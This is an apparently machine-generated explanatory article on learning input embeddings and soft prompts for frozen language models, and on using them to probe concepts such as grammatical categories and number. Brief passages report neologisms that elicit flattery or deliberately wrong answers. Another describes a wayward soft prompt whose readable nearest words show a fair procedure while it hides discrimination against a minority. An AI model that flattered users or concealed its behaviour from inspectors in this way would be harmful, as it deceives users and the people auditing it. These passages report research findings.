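# Extracting Concepts from Language Models by Learning an Input Embedding

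## How an input embedding is learned while the model stays frozen

Learning an input embedding is a way to adapt or study a trained neural network while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay frozen. A language model first converts each word it receives into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and many image generators do the same with the text that describes the picture. Researchers can replace a word's vector with one of their own. They start from some initial vector, measure how far the model's output is from the output they want, and adjust the vector until the two are close. The resulting vector, called a learned embedding, need not match any existing word.

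A soft prompt, which is a sequence of learned embeddings placed before every input, can make a language model do a task such as classification. In textual inversion, a single embedding represents an object shown in a few photographs, so that an image generator can draw it. An embedding can also serve as a neologism, a new word that a user puts in an ordinary sentence to request flattering or deliberately wrong answers from a language model. Because the weights do not change, any effect of the embedding must come from mechanisms already in the model. Learned embeddings can therefore provide evidence about models as well as a way to control them.

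### From text to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one common kind of tokenizer keeps "beautiful" whole but splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Each token has an index that points to a row of numbers in the embedding table. That row is the token's embedding. According to Serret's *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), the table has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers in the open model Llama 3 70B, and about 262,000 rows of 5,376 numbers in Gemma 3 27B, also an open model. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the weights.

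The model's layers can process any vector of the right length, even one that isn't in the embedding table. All vectors of that length make up the embedding space. Llama's vocabulary occupies 128,000 points in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and the other points match no word but can still be used as input.

The vectors pass from the table through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a running sum, in which each layer adds something to the vector it received at every position in the text. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and another part transforms each position separately. The vectors that the layers compute are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model scores each token using a second table, the output table or unembedding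 matrix, which holds one vector per token. It multiplies the numbers in the token's vector by the matching numbers in the vector at the final position and adds up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. To write text, the program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process.

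Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Backpropagation works from the output towards the input to calculate the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, and repeats this many times.

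### The general problem

Learning an embedding uses the same procedure with almost everything switched off. Backpropagation still runs through all the layers down to the input, but the update changes only the vector *e*. Written out, the task is to find

*e*\* = the *e* that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, *e*)

where xᵢ is the i-th of N inputs, with a slot in it for *e*, yᵢ is the output that the researchers want for that input, and p is the probability that the frozen model gives to it. If yᵢ is several tokens long, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the loss is a sum over them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write the objective this way for a single new word, leaving open which loss goes inside the average.

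Every method requires a few choices before training, including where to place *e* and how many vectors to learn. The embedding can go before every input or take the place of a word in a sentence, as in "Give me a ___ answer". A neologism is a single vector, whereas *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) tested soft prompts of 1 to 150 vectors.

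The new embedding's starting value can be random or copied from an existing word's embedding, and the choice of word depends on the purpose. To get a good likeness of an object, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, start from a rough description of it, such as "cat". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, start from words unrelated to the concept, such as "single" for a new word meant to produce flattery. Starting from an unrelated word gives better evidence that training found the concept, since a vector that starts at "cat" and ends near "cat" may not have moved far.

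Methods also use different losses. The likelihood loss above is the simplest, but Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues got better results from one that also contrasts the wanted answer with the model's default answer. An image generator has no next token to predict, so Gal and colleagues use the generator's own training loss, which measures how accurately it removes noise from a picture. Some methods add a penalty on the length of *e*, because training can make it unusually long compared with the rows of real words.

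A new row in the embedding table lets a model read the new word but not produce it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues learn only this row. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) also learns a row in the output table, because some of its training questions ask the model to name the behaviour in a piece of text, and the answer is the new word. In models that use one table for both input and output, the two rows are the same vector.

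### One step by hand

A very small model shows what the procedure does and what it does not determine. Suppose the model has two output words, vectors of two numbers and no layers, so that *e* goes straight to the output table. (Real models also contain this route, which Ferrando and colleagues call the direct path, alongside the routes through the layers.) The first word has the output row (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1), so the first word's score is the first number in *e* and the second word's score is the second number. The target is the first word, *e* starts at (0, 0), and the learning rate is 1.

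At the start both scores are 0, so each word has probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. For this loss, the gradient is the average of the output rows, weighted by their current probabilities, minus the target's row. Here that is (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, which moves *e* to (0.5, −0.5). The exponentials of the new scores are 1.65 and 0.61, so the first word now has probability 1.65 / 2.26 = 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31. A second step moves *e* to (0.77, −0.77) and raises the probability to 0.82. The probability never reaches 1, so *e* keeps getting longer as training continues, unless a penalty on its length stops it.

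The embedding *e* = (1, 0), which gradient descent did not find, gives scores of 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so the first word's probability is 2.72 / 3.72, which is again 0.73. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is 1 in both cases, so any other pair of scores with that difference gives the same probability.

| *e* | Difference between scores | Probability of the target | Loss |
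|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| (100, 99) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Several vectors can therefore work equally well, and the starting value determines which one training produces. From (0.5, 0.5), where the probabilities are also even, the same step leads to (1, 0). The model behaves identically with (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (100, 99), but the vectors look different to an observer. Because (1, 0) is identical to the first word's output row, the observer might conclude that training had rediscovered that word. The vector (0.5, −0.5) looks more like the first word with the second subtracted, and (100, 99) looks like a strong mixture of both.

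The tie is exact here because there are only two output words. With a third, whose row is (1, 1), the target's probability would be 0.51 for (0.5, −0.5) and 0.42 for (1, 0). Real models have many more output words than dimensions, and a training set constrains *e* in many different sentences, so exact ties need not exist. There may still be near ties, but how many is an empirical question.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors

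An ordinary text prompt also changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, but it can only use rows already in the embedding table. A text prompt cannot move gradually from "short" to "brief", so gradient descent does not apply directly and the search has to go through combinations of words. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method works in every case. This worst-case result does not show that good prompts are hard to find in practice.

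The model turns a text prompt into a sequence of embeddings, which is one of the sequences that learning could find. The best learned sequence therefore does at least as well as any text of the same length, as Li and Liang (2021) observed in *Prefix-Tuning*. It can do better even in a tiny system. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with unknown bias, then tried to adapt them to a coin that lands on a given side 20% of the time. They tested all 64 possible prefixes of six flips, and none made the predictions optimal, but six learned vectors did. The drawback of learned embeddings is that people can't read several thousand decimals the way they read a text prompt.

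Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. For the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, storing a fine-tuned copy for one task means storing 11 billion numbers, compared with 20,480 for a soft prompt of five vectors. For interpretation, size matters less than fine-tuning's ability to add something to the model that was not there before. Hewitt and colleagues, in the position paper that introduced the method, point out that a neologism also leaves the model unchanged whenever the word is absent from the input.

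Steering vectors are easy to confuse with learned embeddings because both are vectors and both leave the model's weights unchanged. To apply a steering vector, the program replaces the activations *h* at some layer in the middle of the computation with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Researchers usually obtain *v* by running the model on contrasting prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and taking the average difference in activations. A learned embedding, unlike a steering vector, has a place in the sentence. It replaces a token's embedding at the input and passes through every layer together with the words around it, so a user can write "not" in front of a neologism or join two neologisms with "and".

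Steering vectors share the ambiguity of the toy example. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that some directions in the activations have, to a first approximation, no effect on the output, so adding them to a steering vector doesn't change what it does. They tested this on two language models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, by adding random vectors of length 1 perpendicular to the steering vector. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting texts almost the same as before. The average effect sizes were 0.12 and 0.13, and by convention anything under 0.2 is negligible. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a vector of length 1 may be small next to the steering vector it modifies, and a classifier's score is much coarser than the model's full set of probabilities. The experiment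 also concerns activations in a middle layer, and learned embeddings may be more or less ambiguous.

### Picking out a concept or forcing an output

Suppose researchers have found a vector that reliably makes a frozen model flatter its users. The model may already distinguish flattery from other ways of answering, in which case the vector could activate that concept much as a word would. Or gradient descent may have found an unusual input that only forces the right output, through computations that have little to do with flattery. The training loss can be equally low in both cases.

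There is evidence that learned vectors can produce behaviour in a network that has no concepts. Genewein and colleagues tuned six input vectors for an untrained Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with random weights. With these vectors, the network predicted coin flips nearly as well as the best possible predictor, although its performance fell quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. Finding a vector that works therefore does not prove that training put the corresponding knowledge into the model.

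In the same experiments, the network that had learned to predict coins of every bias could be adapted with a prefix of six vectors to one coin, but not to a mixture in which each sequence comes from one of two coins with opposite biases. Lengthening the prefix to 25 vectors did not help, but adjusting all the weights did. What a network has learned evidently limits what an input vector can make it do, at least in networks with a single layer and an alphabet of two symbols. It remains an open question how strong that limit is in a large language model, where one new vector is learned while billions of trained weights stay fixed.

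## Teaching a frozen network a new word to test what it already knows

Experiments that freeze a network and learn one new input are older than language models. David Rumelhart and Peter Todd published one in 1993, using a small network that stored facts about eight plants and animals. Each plant or animal had its own input unit, and four other input units stood for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Switching on the units for "canary" and "can" made the trained network output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

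Rumelhart and Todd then added an input unit for the sparrow and taught the network that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. Only the connections from the new unit to the next layer could change. The strengths of these connections amount to an embedding, because switching on the unit passes them to the next layer, just as looking up a token passes on its embedding. After training, the sparrow produced almost the same activity in that layer as the robin and the canary. The network also answered that sparrows can grow, move and fly, and that they have skin, wings and feathers, although it had not been trained on these facts about sparrows. For properties on which the robin and the canary differed, such as being red or singing, its outputs were intermediate. Lampinen and McClelland (2017), in *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings*, note that Rumelhart and Todd meant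 this as a model of how people learn concepts, and that Timothy Rogers and McClelland later used it in the same way.

Nothing in the sparrow's training mentioned wings. The frozen connections already linked birds to wings, so training only had to place the new unit among the birds. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (Wilson, Petty and Frank, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. If a model handles a new word correctly in contexts where it has never seen that word, the success must come from what it learned in its earlier training.

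The argument only works if the tests differ from the training examples. Genewein and colleagues got even a random network to predict coin flips, but they had tuned its input vectors on that task. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a network may contain the relevant structure even if gradient descent doesn't find a vector that uses it.

### Learning a word from ten sentences

Lampinen and McClelland tried the procedure on a language model, a recurrent network of the kind common before the Transformer. They picked a word that appeared in only 20 of more than 40,000 newspaper sentences and trained the network without those 20. Then they froze the network and taught it the word using one to ten of the missing sentences, keeping another ten for the test. Learning the word took 100 steps of gradient descent and worked best when it started from the average of the embeddings of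 the other words in the sentence.

The measure of success was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. In an experiment with 100 words, ten sentences per word were enough to make the learned embeddings about as good as those from a network that had seen the words throughout its training. None of the 100 learned embeddings did worse than the simple average it started from.

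A network that learns the new word only from sentences containing it predicts the word too often, which raised perplexity on ordinary text by up to 1%. Mixing in 100 old sentences without the word reduced the increase to at most 0.06%.

Because this network had separate input and output tables, Lampinen and McClelland also trained each of the word's two rows alone. Almost all of the improvement came from the output row. Training only the input row barely helped with one sentence and helped slightly with ten. The network had mainly learned where to expect the word, and much less about what it implies for the surrounding text, perhaps because the neighbouring words already supply most of that information. A neologism in a prompt acts through its input row, so these results support neologisms less strongly than the overall figures suggest.

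The learned vectors also had unusual neighbours. Lampinen and McClelland calculated how similar the new word's output row was to the row of every other word. Between networks trained with the word throughout, these similarities had correlations above 0.9. For most of the words they examined, the row learned afterwards predicted the word about as well as the fully trained row, but the two rows' similarities to other words had almost no correlation.

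### Testing for grammatical categories

Lower perplexity does not show which regularities a network has used. In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (2021), Kim and Smolensky tested whether BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in blanks, has categories such as noun and verb that apply to words it has never seen. They adapted a study in which infants heard made-up words and then new sentences that used those words correctly or incorrectly.

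BERT's vocabulary contains spare tokens that never occurred in its training. Kim and Smolensky took two of them, here called "blick" and "dax", and froze everything except their embeddings. To contrast nouns with verbs, they trained "blick" on a sentence like "A ___ needs two people" and "dax" on one like "She ___ at the group". The two sentences had the same number of words, with the blank in the same place, so BERT could not use position to distinguish the new words.

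The test used 200 other sentences, half missing a noun and half missing a verb. "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", for example, is missing a verb, so BERT is right if it gives "dax" a higher probability than "blick". Random guessing would be right half the time. Kim and Smolensky repeated the experiment for all six pairings of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The results are in the middle column below.

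| Pair of categories | Accuracy after training on two sentences | Accuracy of sampled vectors, without training |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88% | 81% |
| Noun and adjective | 83% | 80% |
| Verb and adjective | 87% | 70% |
| Noun and adverb | 67% | 89% |
| Verb and adverb | 79% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71% | 93% |

BERT did better than chance on every pair, but it learned slowly. It needed an average of 51 passes over the two sentences, at a very high learning rate, whereas an English speaker often needs to hear a new word only once. Kim and Smolensky warn that success does not prove that BERT has a general category of nouns. The vector for "blick" might have ended up close to that of one particular noun, so that BERT treated the two words alike. They proposed testing whether a whole region of the embedding space works, or only isolated points.

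Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, carried out that check. They took 500 known words from each category and placed them on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. During training, the new nouns moved towards the known nouns on this map and the new adjectives towards the known adjectives, wherever they started. Misra and Kim then created new words without any training. They picked random points from the area that each category occupied, converted them back into full embeddings and gave these to BERT as new words. The right-hand column of the table shows how well this worked. Since the sampled vectors were not copies of any particular word, the result suggests that what matters is being in the category's region, rather than happening to land near one particular known word.

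The sampled vectors did better than the trained ones on all three pairs that include adverbs. If the two studies used comparable versions of BERT, BERT distinguishes adverbs better than the original experiment suggested, and it scored low there partly because an adverb is hard to learn from one sentence.

A training run produces a slightly different embedding after every pass, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Kim and Smolensky chose the one that was most accurate on another 200 sentences of the same type as the test, which gives their result a small advantage. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) studies invented verbs such as "pilked" that take a recipient, as "give" does. It uses a more basic criterion, keeping the embedding that the model's predictions most clearly favor in positions where ordinary verbs occur over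 other positions.

### Joining a class and breaking with one

Wilson and colleagues tested finer distinctions than part of speech. English speakers know that "I sprayed the paint onto the door" and "I sprayed the door with the paint" both mean that the paint ends up on the door. Wilson and colleagues taught three models of the BERT family the noun "thax" for the substance and "gorx" for the surface, using 12 short sentences, all in just one of these two structures. They then tested the models on 5,616 sentences in 78 structures, including passives and questions such as "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?". The models put the right new noun in the right place 81% to 89% of the time.

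The embeddings suggest that the models did this by attaching the new words to existing classes of noun. "Thax" had become similar to nouns for substances, and "gorx" to nouns for countable objects. The models then treated the new words as members of those classes. In a further set of sentences, the probabilities of the new nouns correlated at 0.77 to 0.79 with those that the original models gave to ordinary nouns of the same type.

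In the next experiment, Wilson and colleagues invented a verb, "blorked", with six nouns as its possible subjects and six others as its possible objects. They chose nouns that the models did not already tend to put in either position, so that no known verb would be a suitable match. This time, training only the new embedding did not teach the models even the training sentences. Wilson and colleagues had to let all the weights change, with a penalty to protect the model's other predictions. Even then, most of the models did no better than chance on passive sentences.

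The failure with the embedding alone suggests that a new vector can't easily add an arbitrary pattern to a frozen model, as do the limits that Genewein and colleagues found in much smaller networks. The failure isn't conclusive, because another training method might have found a vector that worked.

### Learning singular and plural from pictures

In all of these experiments, the text around the new words contained clues to their grammar. A word that follows "these" or precedes "are" must be plural, and a model could use these pairings without any general concept of grammatical number. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed the clues from the text and put them in pictures. They used the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which accept images as well as text.

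The new nouns, "wug" and "wugs", were each a single token, so the models had no access to the final "s". Their embeddings started from random values centred on the average of 28 common nouns and their 28 plurals, which favours neither singular nor plural. The picture condition used images of an invented creature, either alone or as a pair, with captions such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs" that differed only in the new noun. The text condition had no pictures, but its sentences indicated the number, as in "One wug" and "Several wugs". Each condition had 30 training items, 15 for each noun, and Studdiford and Misra trained 50 pairs of embeddings from different random starting values.

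To decide when to stop training in the picture condition, they kept the embeddings that best matched new pictures to captions that did not reveal the number. This choice therefore could not add any information about verbs. The text condition was less strict, because the choice depended on 280 pairs of sentences that tested grammatical number directly.

The final test had 2,800 pairs of sentences that differed only in the verb, such as "The tiny wug jumps" and "The tiny wug jump". The model was right if it gave the grammatical verb the higher probability. Zero to three other nouns stood between the subject and the verb, with 700 pairs for each count. These nouns were plural when the subject was singular and singular when it was plural, as in "The tiny wug near the cars jumps". People also make more mistakes in such sentences.

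Both models scored above the chance level of 50% with zero to three distracting nouns, whether they had learned the new nouns from pictures or text. They did noticeably better on the same sentences with real nouns, and accuracy on the new nouns fell with more distractors. The smaller model averaged 74.4% with the nouns it had learned from pictures. The choice of pictures mattered somewhat. Pictures of a different creature gave 67.4%, and pictures of pink blobs on a white background gave 69.5%.

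A score of 74.4% is far from perfect, but two simple strategies can't account for it. Treating both new nouns as singular would make the model right about half the time, and matching the verb to the nearest noun would make it wrong in every sentence with a distractor. The number shown in the pictures must therefore have affected the choice of verb, although no training caption had connected either noun with a singular or plural verb.

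The gap between the learned nouns and real nouns is more ambiguous. The models may apply agreement less reliably to unfamiliar words, which would limit how abstract their knowledge is, or 30 examples may not be enough to place the embedding well. Learning from pictures can't be the only cause, since the nouns learned from text also did worse than real ones. The evidence supports the view that the models have a category of grammatical number that new words can join, but not that they apply a rule equally to every noun.

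Both models use the same embedding table for input and output, which may help explain the transfer. For a model to predict the caption under a picture of two creatures, the vector for "wugs" has to resemble the output rows of plural nouns. Because the table is shared, the vector then also resembles those nouns' input embeddings. The results may not carry over to models with separate tables, a question Studdiford and Misra leave for future work.

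### How the new nouns moved

Studdiford and Misra followed the embeddings during training, as Misra and Kim had done with BERT. They averaged the embeddings of 500 real singular nouns to get a vector v_sg, and those of the 500 matching plurals to get v_pl. The difference between the two averages points from plural to singular. The position of a new embedding *e* along this direction is

projection(*e*) = *e* · (v_sg − v_pl) / ‖v_sg − v_pl‖

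where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, and the division gives the direction a length of 1. Movement is the projection after training minus the projection before it, so a noun that becomes more singular has positive movement and one that becomes more plural has negative movement.

In the smaller model, nouns learned from pictures moved by an average of 0.164 for "wug" and −0.118 for "wugs". Nouns learned from text moved by an average of 0.088 and −0.051. All four averages have the expected sign and differ reliably from zero, and the shifts were larger for pictures. These figures measure how far the new nouns moved, not how close they came to the real ones.

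### Four causal tests

Movement in the embedding table does not show that the later layers process the new nouns in the normal way. Studdiford and Misra therefore located the model's machinery for agreement using only real nouns, and afterwards checked whether the same interventions worked on "wug" and "wugs". All four methods change activations in order to turn a singular verb into a plural one, or the reverse:

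- Distributed alignment search learns one direction in a layer's activations. It then replaces the activations' value along that direction with the value from a matching sentence whose subject has the other number.
- The difference-in-means method adds the average difference between the activations for plural and singular sentences, multiplied by 50.
- The probe method trains a simple classifier to tell singular from plural activations and adds the classifier's weights, also multiplied by 50.
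- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate which individual activations matter most for the verb, and copies those from the matching sentence.

The measure of success was the natural logarithm of the factor by which an intervention changed the odds between the two verbs. If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.2, and an intervention swaps the two probabilities, the odds change by a factor of 16 and the score is 2.8. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect.

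The scores for the new nouns were generally positive with every method. In a statistical model of the results from the three layer-by-layer methods, there was no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text. The estimated difference was −0.07 (standard error 0.15), so a modest difference in either direction remains possible. When Studdiford and Misra repeated the tests with four more pairs of embeddings, attribution patching worked less well on the nouns learned from pictures if there were distractors.

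Some of the methods provide stronger evidence than others. Adding a large plural vector just before the verb might make "are" more likely whatever the subject is, so the difference-in-means and probe results could be positive even for a noun without grammatical number. Alignment search and attribution patching copy values from one sentence to another, so they can change the verb only if "wug" and "wugs" already produce different activations in the places that matter for real nouns. Alignment search had the strongest effects on real nouns, and its success with the new ones is the best evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

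### Producing an embedding without a search

All the experiments so far found the new vector by gradient descent, which takes many steps for each word. *CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) instead trained a separate network to produce it in a single pass from a few example sentences. A frozen model related to BERT reads each sentence with the new word hidden. A small trainable layer processes the result, and the system averages that layer's output over the words and then over the sentences. Two more trainable steps turn this average into an input row and an output row for LLaMA-2 7B, a language model that also stays frozen.

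To train the system, Teehan and colleagues replaced real words in ordinary text with a new token. They rewarded embeddings that helped LLaMA predict other passages containing the same word, and that made its internal vectors and scores resemble those the real word would have produced. They also included passages without the word. In early experiments without them, the embeddings became much longer than normal ones, possibly because the new token appeared in every training example.

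One test used 44 fill-in-the-blank questions from a preparation book for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Every answer option was an unknown token that came with example sentences. With the real words, LLaMA answered 75% correctly, and chance was 8.1%. The generated embeddings reached 35.0% with one example sentence per word and 44.5% with four. Putting the same sentences in the prompt instead gave 13.9% and 21.8%. Lampinen and McClelland's method gave 6.8% in both cases, but it ran for only one or two steps of gradient descent because Teehan and colleagues found that more steps made it worse. The comparison shows that a trained generator has an advantage when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show how well a longer, carefully tuned search would do.

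LLaMA could also define words from the embedding alone. After the generator processed one sentence about a creaking attic door that would give anyone the "willies", LLaMA defined the hidden word as "a feeling of unease, usually in the stomach, caused by anxiety or fear". Other definitions matched only the word's general subject. LLaMA defined acupressure, for example, as a substance for healing or soothing part of the body.

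A generated embedding is a less reliable test of what a frozen model contains than an optimised one, because the generator was trained on a great deal of text and may add information from that training. Studdiford and Misra avoided such methods for this reason. Still, LLaMA defined "willies" without access to the example sentence, so its embedding space must contain points outside its own vocabulary that it can use as words and describe in ordinary English.

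## Soft prompts and the failure of reading them by their nearest words

To make a frozen model carry out a whole task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, researchers usually learn a soft prompt, which is a sequence of several embeddings, rather than the embedding of a single new word. Each vector in the prompt has as many dimensions as a word's embedding, so an obvious way to interpret the prompt is to replace each vector with the closest token in the vocabulary and read the result as text. This nearest-neighbour reading looked promising in early 2021, but by the end of that year there was strong evidence against it.

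### Prompt tuning

At the time, the two main ways to apply a large language model to a task were fine-tuning and text prompts. Fine-tuning gave the best results but required a separate copy of the model for every task. Text prompts let one model serve every task but worked less well. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, GPT-3 with text prompts scored 17.5 points below a fine-tuned model one-sixteenth its size. Li and Liang's prefix-tuning was a compromise that kept the model frozen and trained extra vectors at every layer. Lester and colleagues simplified this by learning vectors only at the input, and called the method prompt tuning.

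Lester and colleagues used T5, a family of five models with up to 11 billion weights. These models had learned to fill gaps in text, so the researchers first trained them for 100,000 steps to continue ordinary text. Without this step, only two of the five models worked well, and some of the others never learned to produce a valid answer on many tasks. The researchers then froze the models, put 100 new vectors before the input, and trained these vectors for 30,000 steps to make the correct answer more probable.

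The starting values and the number of vectors mattered less as the models grew. In the smaller models, the embeddings of the task's possible answers were the best starting values, followed by those of common words and then random numbers. In the largest model, the choice made no difference. Most of the models needed more than one vector, though going beyond 20 helped little, and the largest did well with just one. Soft prompts for the largest model also matched fine-tuning on SuperGLUE.

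Soft prompts can now reproduce much more demanding behaviour. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). They froze the earlier model and trained a prompt of 256 vectors on the later model's answers. In 22 of 23 comparisons in mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. With its prompt, one model solved 45.7% of a set of real software problems, up from 24.9% and slightly above the 44.1% its retrained counterpart solved. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues picked the best version of each prompt using the same tests.

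### Signs of words in the vectors

Lester and colleagues found the five vocabulary tokens closest to each vector in their prompts by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The five neighbours usually had similar meanings. One vector was close to "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another to "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the embedding space had no such clusters. Lester and colleagues concluded that prompt tuning learns "word-like" representations.

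Some neighbours were also relevant to the task. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" as neighbours, and about 20% of the questions are about nature or science. The possible answers to a task also appeared among the neighbours. This is weak evidence when the vectors started from those answers, since they may have stayed nearby. But the answers also appeared when training started from random numbers or common words, so training must have moved the vectors towards them in those cases.

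However, the prompts made no sense when read as sentences, and several vectors in a long prompt often had the same nearest token. When a vector's nearest tokens are similar words, such as "entirely" and "completely", the vector lies in an orderly part of the embedding space, but it may not affect the model as those words would. Lester and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### Prompts that match any chosen text

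Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether a prompt's nearest words have to bear any relation to its task. They defined two conversions between text and soft prompts. To turn a text into a soft prompt, they looked up the embedding of each token. To turn a soft prompt *P* into text, they replaced each of its vectors *p* with

word(*p*) = the token *w* whose embedding *e*_w gives the highest dot product *p* · *e*_w

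Let ℓ(*P*) be the loss on a task's test data when *P* precedes the input, and let *P*\* be the best soft prompt of *L* vectors. The waywardness hypothesis states that for every length *L*, model and task there is a small number Δ such that, for any text *T* of *L* tokens, some soft prompt *P*′ satisfies both

|ℓ(*P*′) − ℓ(*P*\*)| < Δ and word(*P*′) = *T*

where word(*P*′) is the text obtained from all the vectors in order. The text *T* can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it. Everything depends on how small Δ is, since the first condition would be trivial for a very large Δ. The hypothesis is therefore a matter for experiment.

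To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss:

ℓ′(*P*) = ℓ(*P*) + γ ‖*P* − *E*(*T*)‖² / *L*

Here *E*(*T*) is the sequence of embeddings for the chosen text, the squared double bars mean the sum of all squared differences, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments mostly used γ = 0.01, which pulls the vectors only weakly towards the text. At that strength, moving every vector a distance of 1 from its word adds 0.01 to the loss, whereas guessing between two equally likely answers gives a loss of 0.69.

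Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and five classification tasks. They chose 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For each combination of task and text, they trained two prompts of the same length, one with the penalty and one without, both starting from the embeddings of the chosen text. The table gives averages over all 62 texts and three training runs. Word overlap is an F1 score, which is 100% when the prompt's nearest words match the chosen text completely.

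| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Word overlap with chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News, four topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Questions, six types of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another graded film reviews about as well as an ordinary soft prompt, although its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

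An overlap of 94% typically means that one word is wrong. In the few examples that Khashabi and colleagues print, the wrong word is sometimes related to the task. In a prompt for grading reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and in a prompt for news topics, "Category" replaced an "and". These words resemble the answers and topic words that Lester and colleagues found, so nearest words may reflect the task when nothing constrains them. Other wrong words, such as "GoPro" in a film-review prompt, have no obvious connection to the task.

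Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and trained prompts to match them. If a prompt's nearest words reflected its function, matching an accurate description should reduce accuracy less than matching an irrelevant text. But on average, accuracy fell by 1.6% relative to unpenalised prompts for the accurate descriptions and by 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. The comparison would be more informative with a newer model, because GPT-2 was trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, so even an accurate description might not have helped it much.

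With prompts of only four vectors, Khashabi and colleagues could not get the overlap above 60% without losing accuracy, whereas prompts of 14 or more gave a nearly perfect match. They did not test a single vector, so their experiment does not show that a neologism can have an arbitrary nearest word.

For longer prompts, waywardness creates a security problem. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but its nearest words describe a fair procedure, and the company could show customers those words. Customers who test the prompt on a few applications might not notice the discrimination.

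### Why so many prompts share the same words

Khashabi and colleagues explain their results in two steps. The first is that infinitely many vectors have the same word as their nearest neighbour, even though each word has only one embedding. If the word closest to "cat" is at a distance of 2, for example, every vector less than 1 away from "cat" is closer to "cat" than to any other word. This argument works for any true measure of distance. The dot product isn't one, but many vectors still share a nearest word under it, because doubling a vector doubles all its dot products and so the same word still has the highest.

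This shows only that there are many vectors to choose from, not that they do different things. They can do different things because a deep network can turn small differences in its input into very different outputs, and a soft prompt passes through every layer. In a model without layers, like the toy example with two output words, reading a vector by its nearest word under the dot product would work perfectly, because the model scores its output words by the same calculation and the nearest word would be its most likely output. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, but its layers transform the vector in between.

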